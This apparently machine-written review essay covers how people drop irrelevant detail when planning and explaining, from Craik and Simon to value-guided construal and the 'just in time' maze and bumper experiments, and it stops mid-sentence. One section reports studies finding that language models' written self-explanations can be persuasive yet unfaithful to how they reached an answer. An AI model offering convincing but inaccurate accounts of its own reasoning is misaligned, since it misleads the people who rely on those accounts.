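# How people ignore irrelevant detail in solving and explaining problems, and what this implies for machine explanations

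## Mental models, abstraction and explanation

A mental model is a representation in a person's mind of some part of the world. The person can run it as a simulation to predict what will happen, to plan, or to explain what has already happened. Mental models leave out most of what people could represent, and psychologists want to know how people choose what to leave out and how often they choose badly. Computer scientists have a more practical interest because AI systems now make or inform many decisions and people ask for the reasons, but a full account of what happened inside the machine is far too long for anyone to follow.

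Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the question, because a detail is irrelevant when omitting it would not change the answer. A satellite photograph of a county shows roofs, hedges, parked cars and the colour of every field, which a road map leaves out. Nearly all of this is irrelevant to someone driving from one town to the next, and the map is better without it. But the map is useless to a farmer who wants to know which fields flooded last week, because it omits the colour of the fields.

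### A small-scale model in the head

Kenneth Craik's 1943 book introduced the concept of mental models, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*. Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who spent part of the Second World War studying how people cope with cockpits and military control panels. *What are mental models?*, an online introduction to the theory, quotes an earlier version of the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the premises and then experiments on it mentally.

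Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided thinking into three steps. A person translates an external process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building the bridge. Craik's favourite comparison was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the water at a given port.

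For Craik, the tide predictor is a model because it works in the same way as the tide "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". It can leave out salt and fish because people use it only to predict the tide. Craik also wrote that any working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere. People use models anyway because they are cheap, quick and convenient. Shipbuilders, for example, tested a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank.

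He offered all this as a hypothesis and called the anatomical evidence for it scanty. He did not explain how a mind decides which aspects are worth copying.

### Representing a problem and searching for its solution

The same gap appeared a generation later in the work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote computer programs that imitated people solving puzzles. *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as it stood in 1970, distinguishes the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, and the problem space is how a particular person represents the problem to work on it. On their account, people solve a problem by searching the problem space.

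In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters can be assigned to the remaining nine digits in 362,880 ways. Simon and Newell estimated that trying them at five a minute would take about a month, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They start with the most constrained column, the right-hand one, where 5 + 5 means that T is 0 with 1 to carry. From there they keep moving to whichever column has the fewest unknowns.

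Unlike the first example, which relies on clever searching, the second requires no searching. A tennis club has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants the pairings that need the fewest matches. Someone who pictures the possible draws has far too many to compare. The solution is to track only the number of players left. Each match eliminates one, so it takes 108 matches to get from 109 players to a winner, whatever the draw. This second representation leaves out who plays whom, so there is no need to compare draws.

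In Simon and Newell's account, people need such shortcuts because they think one step at a time, with a short-term memory that holds about seven symbols. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers about how people arrive at a good problem space. Ohlsson (2012) still judged the theory seriously incomplete, largely because nobody had explained where problem spaces come from. Recent experiments in which people plan routes through mazes address that question directly.

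### Removal and grouping

Counting players instead of tracing the draw is an example of abstraction. An abstraction is a representation that keeps some distinctions in its object and drops others. The two basic ways to make one are removal and grouping. Removal leaves out an item or condition, as the road map leaves out hedges. Grouping treats several distinct things as one, as the map does when it uses the same red line for smooth and potholed roads.

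Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, define both operations precisely and call the second clustering. Their toy example is the rule that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in a habitat that shows it needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Water and mud count as such habitats, but sand does not. Suppose there are only three flowers to classify.

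| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spiky | water | larger than leaves | yes |
| 2 | spiky | mud | smaller than leaves | no |
| 3 | spiky | sand | larger than leaves | no |

All three flowers have spiky leaves, so the leaves don't affect the classification, and removal deletes them from the rule. Water and mud always lead to the same conclusion, so grouping merges them into "water or mud". The shorter rule classifies the flowers the same way as the long one.

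The general condition is an equation. Let *P* be the full set of rules, *F* the facts of one case, *AS* the conclusions that follow from rules and facts together, and *m* the simplification. The details that *m* drops are irrelevant if, for every case *F* in a chosen set,

*m*(*AS*(*P* ∪ *F*)) = *AS*(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*)).

In words: reasoning in full and then simplifying has to give the same result as simplifying first and then reasoning.

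The phrase "in a chosen set" matters as much as the equation. If the set gains a fourth flower with smooth leaves, a watery habitat and a large head, the full rule gives no scent but the short rule gives a scent, so the leaves become relevant again. Someone who had learned only the short rule would not know that the leaves now matter.

### Causes, contrasts and selection

Most everyday explanations are about causes, and there is a standard way of writing causes down. A causal model is a set of variables with a statement of how changing some of them changes others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

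- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 0 for no and 1 for yes. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, it comes out well done. If something outside the model forces the flame down to 1, we replace the second equation with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention affects only what comes later in the causal chain. We can use a causal model to predict the effects of changes that nobody has made, which we can't do with just a list of things that tend to occur together.

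A flame also needs oxygen, which the three equations omit on the assumption that there will be enough of it. This is the same kind of simplification as deleting the spiky leaves, and both are safe as long as the cases stay the same.

Actual events have a great many causes. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis considers a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had causes in turn. The driver's paternal grandmother had to be born, and somebody had to sell petrol. Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Nobody could know or convey the whole history, so every explanation selects from it. If one person blames the tire, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, they may agree about what happened and disagree only about which part matters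 for the inquiry at hand. There is also no single right way to divide the history into parts. The baldness of a tire, for example, can be treated as one cause or as two, the baldness of its inner half and that of its outer half.

What an explanation includes often depends on how the question is worded or what the asker left unsaid. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys the philosophy and psychology of explanation for AI researchers. The first finding it lists is that people ask contrastive questions, of the form "why this rather than that?", though they often leave the "that", called the foil, unspoken. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

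The foil also determines which details are irrelevant. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why a creature is a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that it has eight legs and beetles have six. Stingers are irrelevant because neither has one. But if the question is why a creature is a bee rather than a fly, the program should mention the bee's stinger and leave out the number of legs, since both have six.

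Some philosophers whom Miller cites, Van Bouwel and Weber, deny that every why-question hides a foil. A person may simply be curious how something came about, and then wants the unbroken chain of causes. They seem right about curiosity. But people mostly ask why when something has surprised them, and a surprise comes with a foil built in, namely whatever they had expected. (Philosophers have also proposed general rules for how much detail a good explanation should carry, which is a separate dispute.)

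### What a machine explanation has to do

A machine explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. What the account should include depends greatly on who the person is. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. A mechanic wants to know that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the driver wants to know that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Broniatowski uses "explanation" only for the mechanic's version and calls the driver's an "interpretation", which should contain no more detail than the decision requires. The definition above covers both.

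A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers learned in training), adds up the products, applies a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. Anyone who has the network can print out every step, so the difficulty in explaining it is not that anything is hidden. The printout would even amount to a causal model, with variables, equations and complete freedom to intervene.

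A full list of a neural network's weights and operations would not explain the network to the person holding it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers have this information, yet neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the length of the description. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found comparably short rules for Go. Networks that classify everyday photographs are hard to compress below roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions mean nothing to a human reader, whose short-term memory holds seven symbols. Miller similarly criticises his own field, arguing that extracting a causal chain and showing it to someone does not by itself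 explain anything.

There may be a level in between. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this approach works for neural networks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas a network that recognises objects has stored countless particulars about the world that do not average out. They accept that a lossy description could still be useful in practice. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that a satisfying account is not guaranteed, but that it is reasonable to expect one more compact than a list of every weight and activity. It also warns that researchers who test their methods on hand-picked, easily understood examples may find the simple mechanisms they already expected.

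### Faithful and plausible

A short account can also be false, unlike the printout. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the machine's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with the program's supposed reasons. If the reasons are convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons.

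Reading an explanation more carefully will not show whether it matches how the machine works, because anyone who could tell by reading it would already understand the machine and would not need the explanation. Nor does it prove a match if people make better decisions with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

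Language models have made the problem more pressing, because they write fluent explanations of their own answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning may set out a valid route to its answer without being the route that the computation took. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cites studies from the same year in which people often found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Tools that put a model's internal state into ordinary words have the same problem. A description of a model "deciding to soften bad news" is very easy to believe, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses it as an example of an account that could be unfaithful.

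Checking whether an explanation is true of a model's computation is still an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results vary across tasks and models. Every step of the model's arithmetic can be inspected, but nobody can tell from it whether a sentence about "softening bad news" describes it correctly.

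A short explanation can't be expected to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will differ from that process for some inputs. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, which is close to what Craik asked of a model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations of a machine are often the least useful to non-experts. The explanations people accept most readily leave out what people are used to leaving out, whether or not the machine's output depended on it. This raises the question of whether machines should explain themselves at the level of detail at which people think.

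## Which details people keep in mind when they plan

Simon and Newell could describe how people search a problem space but not how they find a good one. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) give the most developed answer for planning in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They propose that people choose which elements of a task to represent by weighing how well they will do with those elements against how much they must hold in mind. They call the chosen subset a construal and the theory value-guided construal.

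Icard and Goodman (2015) explored the general idea earlier in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, where they asked how the mind disregards causal knowledge that seems irrelevant. They treated this as a question of which part of a person's full model of the world best balances accurate predictions against the computation needed to make them. Ho and colleagues calculated such a balance for every obstacle in a set of mazes, then compared the results with what more than 800 people noticed and remembered.

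### What a construal is worth

Ho and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard way in AI to describe a problem that takes several steps to solve. It consists of the possible states of the world, including the starting state, the available actions, a transition function and a utility function. The transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The utility function scores how good each state is. In a maze, the state is the square where the player stands, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Each step subtracts 1 from the total utility until the player reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest route.

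A plan, *π*, specifies what to do in each state. Its value from a given state is the utility of that state plus the expected value of wherever the plan leads next:

*V*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) + E[*V*(*s*′)].

Most earlier theories of planning took the representation of the task as fixed and looked for shortcuts in the search, such as thinking only a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues let the person change the representation. They break the transition function into separate cause-effect relations, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. "Walk into the couch and you stop" is one such relation, and "pull the coffee table and it moves" is another. A construal *c* is a subset of these relations, and the person plans as if the others did not exist:

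*P_c*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), multiplying over the relations in *c*.

Because the formula multiplies the relations together, a single relation can rule out an outcome. A construal that includes the couch gives any move into the couch a probability of practically zero, while one that omits it lets the imagined walker pass straight through. This abstraction by removal changes only the transition function and leaves the states, actions and goal as they were.

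Someone can therefore make an excellent plan for a room that doesn't exist. Ho and colleagues imagine a person who thinks about pulling the coffee table, ignores the couch, and backs into it. So they score a plan by what happens when the person carries it out in the real room, and then subtract a point for each relation in the construal. They call the result the value of representation:

VOR(*c*) = *U*(*π_c*) − |*c*|.

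Here *π_c* is the best plan for the imagined task, *U*(*π_c*) is what that plan achieves in the real task, and |*c*| is the number of relations in the construal.

Suppose a room contains a couch, a lamp and a bookshelf, and only the couch stands between a person and the door. Reaching the door takes 8 steps with a plan that accounts for the couch, but 14 with one that ignores it, because the person walks into the couch and then has to go around it.

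| What the person represents | Utility of the plan | Items | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| the lamp or the bookshelf | −14 | 1 | −15 |
| the lamp and the bookshelf | −14 | 2 | −16 |
| the couch | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| the couch and one other item | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| all three | −8 | 3 | −11 |

The best construal includes only the couch. A complete and accurate picture of the room scores two points lower, because it loses a point for each of the lamp and the bookshelf, and including them saves no steps.

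When each item subtracts one point, an obstacle is worth representing if doing so saves more than one step. If each item subtracted 7 points instead, the best construal would be empty (−14, against −15 for the couch), and the person would do better to leave out the couch and walk into it. So the theory predicts that people drop irrelevant details and also details that would change the outcome too little to be worth the effort of representing them.

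(The example is gentler than the model. In the mazes the simulated player never revises a plan, so a plan that runs into a forgotten wall keeps pushing against it forever. Ho and colleagues discount each later step by 1 per cent, which limits the loss to 100 points.)

Scoring obstacles one at a time doesn't work. If two obstacles together close off a corridor, knowing about only one of them is useless, because the planner will plan a route through the other. Ho and colleagues therefore had a computer try every construal, meaning every subset of the obstacles, which gives 128 for a maze with seven obstacles.

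Finally, they assume that people usually but not always pick the best construal. The probability of choosing *c* is proportional to exp(VOR(*c*)/*α*), where a smaller *α* means fewer lapses. The chance that a person has an obstacle in mind is the total probability of the construals that contain it. In the living room, with *α* = 1, that chance is 99 per cent for the couch and 27 per cent for the lamp. Ho and colleagues set *α* to 0.1 for their preregistered predictions about the mazes. At that value, the lamp's chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

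### Seven obstacles in a maze

The mazes were grids of 11 by 11 squares with a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles shaped like Tetris pieces. Players used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal, and earned a small bonus if they kept moving. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed every time, so nobody could rely on habit. In the first experiment the whole maze stayed visible, so if people failed to notice an obstacle, it wasn't because it was hidden.

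Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people who each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, the computer highlighted the obstacles one by one and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" People answered on an eight-point scale. The theory divides the 84 obstacles into those that people should probably represent and those they should probably leave out, and the average awareness ratings divided them in much the same way. The match was far from perfect, but the association was large by the usual conventions.

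This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may not remember well how aware they were of something. Also, the obstacles that matter to a plan are often beside the route, so a player who only noticed what the dot passed would give similar ratings.

A second experiment dealt with part of this by making the obstacles vanish at the first step, so players had to plan the whole route before moving. In half the trials, the computer stopped players after two steps, and they gave their ratings straight away. The theory predicted the ratings about as well as before.

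The best test used four "critical" mazes in which a relevant obstacle lies far from the best path. Such an obstacle can matter because it closes off a route that would otherwise be attractive. For example, two corridors might lead towards the goal, with a block at the far end of the left one. A good player goes right and never comes near the block, but a player who didn't know about it might well go left.

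Ho and colleagues also replaced the ratings with a memory test that had right answers. After finishing a maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in it. They were more often right, and more confident, about the obstacles that, according to the theory, a planner should represent. Another group rated their awareness of obstacles in the same mazes, with the same result.

All these measures come after the planning is over. To watch planning as it happened, Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles and let people uncover them one at a time by hovering over them with the mouse. They ran this version with 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the critical ones. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they stayed on each. (Others have begun to use the theory in reverse, as in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*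 (2025), to infer from people's behaviour which objects they are ignoring.)

### Looking, moving and searching

A person who plans a route also looks at the maze and moves through it, and either activity could leave memories unrelated to planning. Ho and colleagues ran a control experiment for each. In one, 88 new participants saw the critical mazes as mere patterns while they watched for a red dot. Each looked at a pattern for as long as an earlier player had studied the maze before moving. In the other, 80 new participants collected "breadcrumbs" along the path an earlier player had taken, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Both groups then took the same recall test as the planners.

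The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for the two control groups. For recall accuracy, the coefficient on the theory's predictions fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. It fell from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness. Looking and moving can therefore explain much of what had seemed like planning in the confidence and awareness data. The recall results, which changed much less, are the strongest evidence in the paper.

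Ho and colleagues also had to rule out an older explanation, that people hold the whole maze in mind, search through possible moves, and notice some obstacles more than others only because their imagined moves bump into them. To test this, they ran two standard search algorithms on each maze 200 times and counted how often the search bumped into each obstacle. If the explanation were right, people would most notice obstacles near the start and in dead ends that look promising. Other rival predictors included how close an obstacle is to a bottleneck, how much it overlaps with the squares a player would cross if the maze were empty, and its distance from the start, the goal and the path.

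Ho and colleagues then put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time to see how much worse the model fit the data. The table gives the loss of fit for the two most important predictors, measured in AIC. This score balances fit against the number of predictors. A larger loss means the other predictors were less able to make up for the missing one.

| Measure | Loss without value-guided construal | Loss without distance from the path |
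|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness, obstacles vanish at first step | 280 | 508 |
| Awareness, as above but stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 |
| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 0 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 |
| Hovering, original mazes | 292 | 163 |
| Hovering, critical mazes | 181 | 15 |

The search algorithms contributed much less, with a loss of at most 95 on any measure. But in the original mazes, distance from the path explained the awareness ratings better than value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal explained the ratings clearly better only in the critical mazes, which Ho and colleagues designed to separate relevance from nearness. People seem to notice both what their plan depends on and what they happen to pass.

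(The version of the theory in this comparison is a more flexible one, in which the player can change construal on the way at a cost of one point for each item added.)

### The cost of choosing a construal

These results show that people's memories match the best construal fairly well, but they don't show how people find it. Ho and colleagues say that they tried every subset only to work out the ideal answer, and that people presumably do something else.

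Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that scoring a construal exactly requires simulating the full scene, which is the work the construal was supposed to save. To find out that the lamp can safely be ignored, a planner has to compare a plan made without the lamp with what would happen in the real room, lamp included. Representing everything in the first place would be less work. The table for the living room has the same problem, because nobody could fill in the −14 for an ignored couch without knowing about the couch. The number of construals also doubles with each new object, so seven obstacles give 128 and twenty would give more than a million.

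A defender of value-guided construal can reply that it only sets a standard, which people could meet without scoring construals, just as light takes the quickest path between two points without comparing paths. Ho and colleagues present the theory in roughly this way, and the reply does defend the standard. But people do compute something when they look at a maze, and if they couldn't be scoring construals, we need another explanation for why their construals match the standard.

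Chen and colleagues consider two existing proposals. One is that people learn from experience which kinds of detail are worth representing, but what they learn doesn't carry over easily to new tasks, and every maze in these experiments was new. The other is that people try out different construals until their time runs out, which wastes the effort put into the ones they discard. In *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a summary for general readers in TheScienceBreaker, Ho had suggested a third possibility, that a person could start with the simplest construal and add obstacles only as needed.

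### Adding obstacles only when they get in the way

Chen and colleagues turned that possibility into a working model. They call it "just in time", after the practice in manufacturing and computing of putting off a task until something needs its result. At the outset the model represents only the player, the goal and the black cross, which is the same in every maze. It then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate: plan a route around the obstacles represented so far, and take one imagined step along it.
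2. Look ahead: check the next square of the route against the maze on the screen.
3. Encode: if an obstacle occupies that square, add it to the representation and plan a new route from the current position.
4. Forget: drop some obstacles at random, with a higher chance for those that have not mattered for a while.

The construal is whatever is in the representation at the end. In the living room, the first imagined route runs straight to the door. After a few steps it meets the couch, so the model adds the couch and plans a way around it. The imagined walker then reaches the door without meeting the lamp or the bookshelf, so the construal contains only the couch. The model finds this construal, the best of the eight possible, in one imagined walk.

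This works because the scene serves as a kind of memory. The model can start with a route that goes through solid furniture, since a glance at the real room will expose the mistake before it matters. For the same reason, it doesn't need to classify the lamp as irrelevant in advance.

The model plans its routes with a noisy version of a standard route-finding algorithm that favours squares near the goal. Chen and colleagues added a preference for straight lines, because it is easier to keep pressing the same key. Different runs can give different routes, so they averaged over many runs to get a probability for each obstacle, which they could compare with the data from Ho and colleagues.

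The just-in-time model correlated better with people's behaviour than value-guided construal did on all nine measures that Chen and colleagues reanalysed. The difference was largest for how often people uncovered each obstacle by hovering over it. On the original mazes, the just-in-time model's correlation was 0.88, against 0.65 for value-guided construal, and on the critical mazes it was 0.95 against 0.74. On the recall test the two models were nearly tied, at 0.95 and 0.93, though the just-in-time model has one fewer adjustable parameter.

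The hovering result deserves some caution. In that version of the task, the obstacles stay hidden until the mouse finds them, so people had to discover the maze bit by bit, much as the just-in-time model does. Value-guided construal assumes a planner who can already see all the obstacles. The recall test is fairer in this respect, but it does little to distinguish the two models because their predictions for it correlate at 0.95.

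Chen and colleagues also asked which method would be most efficient for a planner. They generated 40 random mazes and scored each method on the length of its route, the amount of computing and the number of obstacles it represented in memory, under many different weightings of the three. The just-in-time model scored best under most of them. Value-guided construal scored best only when computing had no weight and memory had little. When computing had a large weight and memory a small one, representing every obstacle scored best.

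On average, the just-in-time model also represented fewer obstacles than value-guided construal, which is surprising because value-guided construal is supposed to find the best simplification. The difference arises because a player following value-guided construal has to get through the maze on a plan that was never checked along the way. In one of the random mazes, this meant representing every obstacle, since leaving out any of them allowed some plan to get stuck. The just-in-time model represented about half of the obstacles in that maze because it needs only those on the route it imagines.

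### Where the two accounts disagree

The models make clearly different predictions in two situations. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but something further on blocks one of them. According to value-guided construal, everyone should represent the blockage, because the choice of route depends on it. On the just-in-time account, people will represent it only if they happen to start by imagining the blocked route.

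Value-guided construal and the just-in-time model make different predictions about an obstacle that changes the course of events but not the result. Value-guided construal predicts that people will ignore the obstacle, because leaving it out would not make their plan worse. The just-in-time model predicts that they will represent it anyway, because their simulation encounters it.

Chen and colleagues tested both predictions with pictures of a ball hanging above a field of bumpers. The task is to predict where the ball will land. The model's simulated ball bounces with some random error, and the model adds a bumper when the ball comes close to it. In a first experiment, 220 people made such predictions, and on a third of the trials they also had to pick out the true position of one bumper from two options. This did little to separate the accounts. The just-in-time model correlated with recall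 at 0.87 and value-guided construal at 0.82. (The best-fitting rate of forgetting was zero, so the fourth step of the model did no work here.)

In the second experiment, with 50 people, Chen and colleagues divided the ground into five buckets and designed the boards so that the predictions would conflict. Some boards tested people on a bumper that the ball would hit only about half the time, but that would send it to a different bucket if it did. The others tested them on a bumper that the ball was certain to hit, but that would almost certainly make no difference to which bucket it landed in.

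People had better recall of the bumper that made no difference than of the one that did. The just-in-time model's predictions, with settings unchanged from the first experiment, had a correlation of 0.84 with their recall. The correlation for value-guided construal was −0.65, so it predicted the order backwards.

The bumper is an irrelevant detail because it never changes which bucket the ball lands in, but people still kept it in mind. This makes sense if they build their representation as they go, because they can only discover that the bounce makes no difference by imagining it, and by then the bumper is already in memory. On this account, people leave out the details they never encounter while working out the answer.

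The result comes from only 50 people and fifteen boards. Chen and colleagues also partly devised the version of value-guided construal that failed, because Ho and colleagues had defined a construal's utility by the success of a person's actions, and here people only made predictions. Chen and colleagues instead scored a construal by how closely its predictions matched those made with every bumper included. And a memory test shows what people retained, which may be more than they needed. Still, an earlier study, *"Just In Time" representations for mental simulation in intuitive physics* (2023), also found that the best predictor of memory for an object was how often the ball could be expected to touch it.

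Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 100 people each, to test whether people simply remember whatever they look at as their eyes follow the imagined ball. In one, some objects were solid and others were painted on the wall, so the ball would pass in front of them. People remembered an object better when it was solid, mainly if the ball would hit it early on. Being solid made no difference for objects that the ball would never reach.

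The other experiment used teleporters, which move the ball from an entrance to an exit elsewhere on the board. If the entrance and exit swap places, the board looks almost the same but the ball takes a completely different path. People picked the right position 69 per cent of the time for objects that the ball would hit, but did no better than chance for objects it would miss. So the layout of the board can't explain what they remembered.

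Both tasks suit the just-in-time model unusually well. Things affect each other only when they touch, so it is enough to look a short way ahead, whereas someone planning a journey around a strike that starts next week has to look further. The scene also stays visible, nothing moves until the player does, and the instructions identify the object to follow. Outside the laboratory, people have to work out for themselves what to follow, and they can miss a relevant moving object if nobody points it out. Chen and colleagues expect that people combine the two methods in familiar places. Someone planning a route across their home town probably starts with a few landmarks that have proved useful before and fills in the rest on the way.

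### What attention lets in

So far an obstacle's position has mattered only through its effect on the route or the ball. But people's visual attention also spreads to neighbouring things, whether or not they are relevant. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues looked for signs of this in the maze data. They reanalysed the awareness ratings from the first two experiments by Ho and colleagues, leaving out the hovering experiments because people there could not see all the obstacles at once. They also ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people, who had six seconds to study each maze while an eye tracker checked that they kept their eyes on its centre.

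When people reported being aware of one obstacle, they tended to report more awareness of the obstacles closest to it than of those furthest away. This was true of both relevant and irrelevant obstacles, even after da Silva Castanheira and colleagues controlled for the predictions of value-guided construal. So people can include an irrelevant obstacle in a construal because it is next to a relevant one, and they are more likely to miss a relevant obstacle that is among irrelevant ones.

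People also divide their attention more easily between left and right than in other ways. When most of the relevant obstacles were in the left or right half of the maze, people's ratings came closer to the ideal construal. The effect was small but appeared in all three data sets, and it didn't matter which side the obstacles were on. People also solved these mazes faster and kept closer to the shortest path. Dividing the maze into top and bottom gave no consistent result. In three of the mazes, people on average concentrated on the wrong side, and their ratings matched the theory poorly.

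People differed considerably in which obstacles they kept in mind. Some concentrated on one side of the maze even when the relevant obstacles were spread over both, and they tended to do this in both kinds of maze. People whose ratings of an obstacle depended most on its neighbours also had the sparsest representations. They were highly aware of a few obstacles and only slightly aware of the rest.

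To capture the effect of neighbours, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues modified value-guided construal by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares. The result resembles a spotlight too wide to pick out a single obstacle. The modified model fitted the ratings better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, all of the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

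A reviewer of *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* pointed out that the modified model first works out the ideal construal and then blurs it, which is an odd way for a mind to work. The paradox that Chen and colleagues described also applies to this model. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues agree that value-guided construal is not a plausible account of the mental process. They suggest that attention may first filter the obstacles by their rough position, after which a just-in-time process picks among those that remain. Nobody has yet tested that combination.

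Another objection was that the study relied on what people said about their own awareness. In reply, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues compared the awareness ratings with the other measures that Ho and colleagues had collected from separate groups. Obstacles with high ratings were mostly the same ones that other people recalled correctly (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76), which gives some support to the ratings.

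In the new experiment, people solved mazes faster when their awareness ratings departed further from the predictions of value-guided construal. This is awkward for the theory, because the case for it rests on the idea that good construals improve performance. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that other factors, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both the ratings and the speed. They may be right, but people solved 95 per cent of these mazes within 20 seconds and by a route close to the shortest, so a poor construal could have done little harm. Harder mazes would better test whether good construals help.

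None of these models allows for simplifying by grouping obstacles. They keep or drop each obstacle separately, so three blocks in a row count as three items, although a person may well see them as a single wall.

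## How coarsely people describe causes

In the maze experiments, people could only keep or drop ready-made obstacles. Anyone who builds a causal model from scratch must decide which variables to include and how finely to divide each one into values. Philosophers call this the variable choice problem. For example, a parent who wants to understand a toddler's tantrums could consider whether the child had a nap, how long the nap lasted, or what time of day it was. The parent would be using removal if they left out the time of day, and grouping if they treated all naps alike regardless of length.

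A model that records a nap's length in minutes and one that records only "nap" or "no nap" can both be accurate, so the facts alone don't determine which to use. Scientists often choose whatever variables their instruments and modelling techniques can handle, and *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends this as a legitimate reason. But that reason doesn't help a parent who could easily note down the minutes and wonders whether to bother.

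### Proportionality and stability

The philosopher Stephen Yablo invented the standard example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" correctly conveys which targets the pigeon will peck, whereas "It pecked because the target was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one.

Philosophers say that the second explanation is more proportional. Roughly, a description of a cause is proportional if it is detailed enough to show which changes in the cause would change the effect. James Woodward, who has done much to develop the idea, now accepts that a variable with three values (scarlet, other red, not red) can be as proportional as one with two (red, not red). Both variables predict every peck, so the simpler one is sufficient. If the trainer had rewarded only pecks at scarlet targets,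 the simpler variable would be less proportional, because it would not show which red targets the pigeon pecks at.

Unlike proportionality, which is a guide to grouping details, stability is a guide to which details can be left out. A causal relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in a wide range of circumstances. Woodward's example of an unstable relation is the effect on reading of a genetic mutation that typically leads to dyslexia. The mutation prevents some people from learning to read where schools do nothing for dyslexic children, but it makes much less difference where schools treat dyslexia early. Someone who leaves schooling out of the model will therefore misjudge the mutation's effect in places where schools treat dyslexia differently.

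### Counting the information lost

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, measure both virtues with a single quantity. They ask how much a person would learn about the effect, on average, from finding out how somebody had set the cause. They call this causal mutual information:

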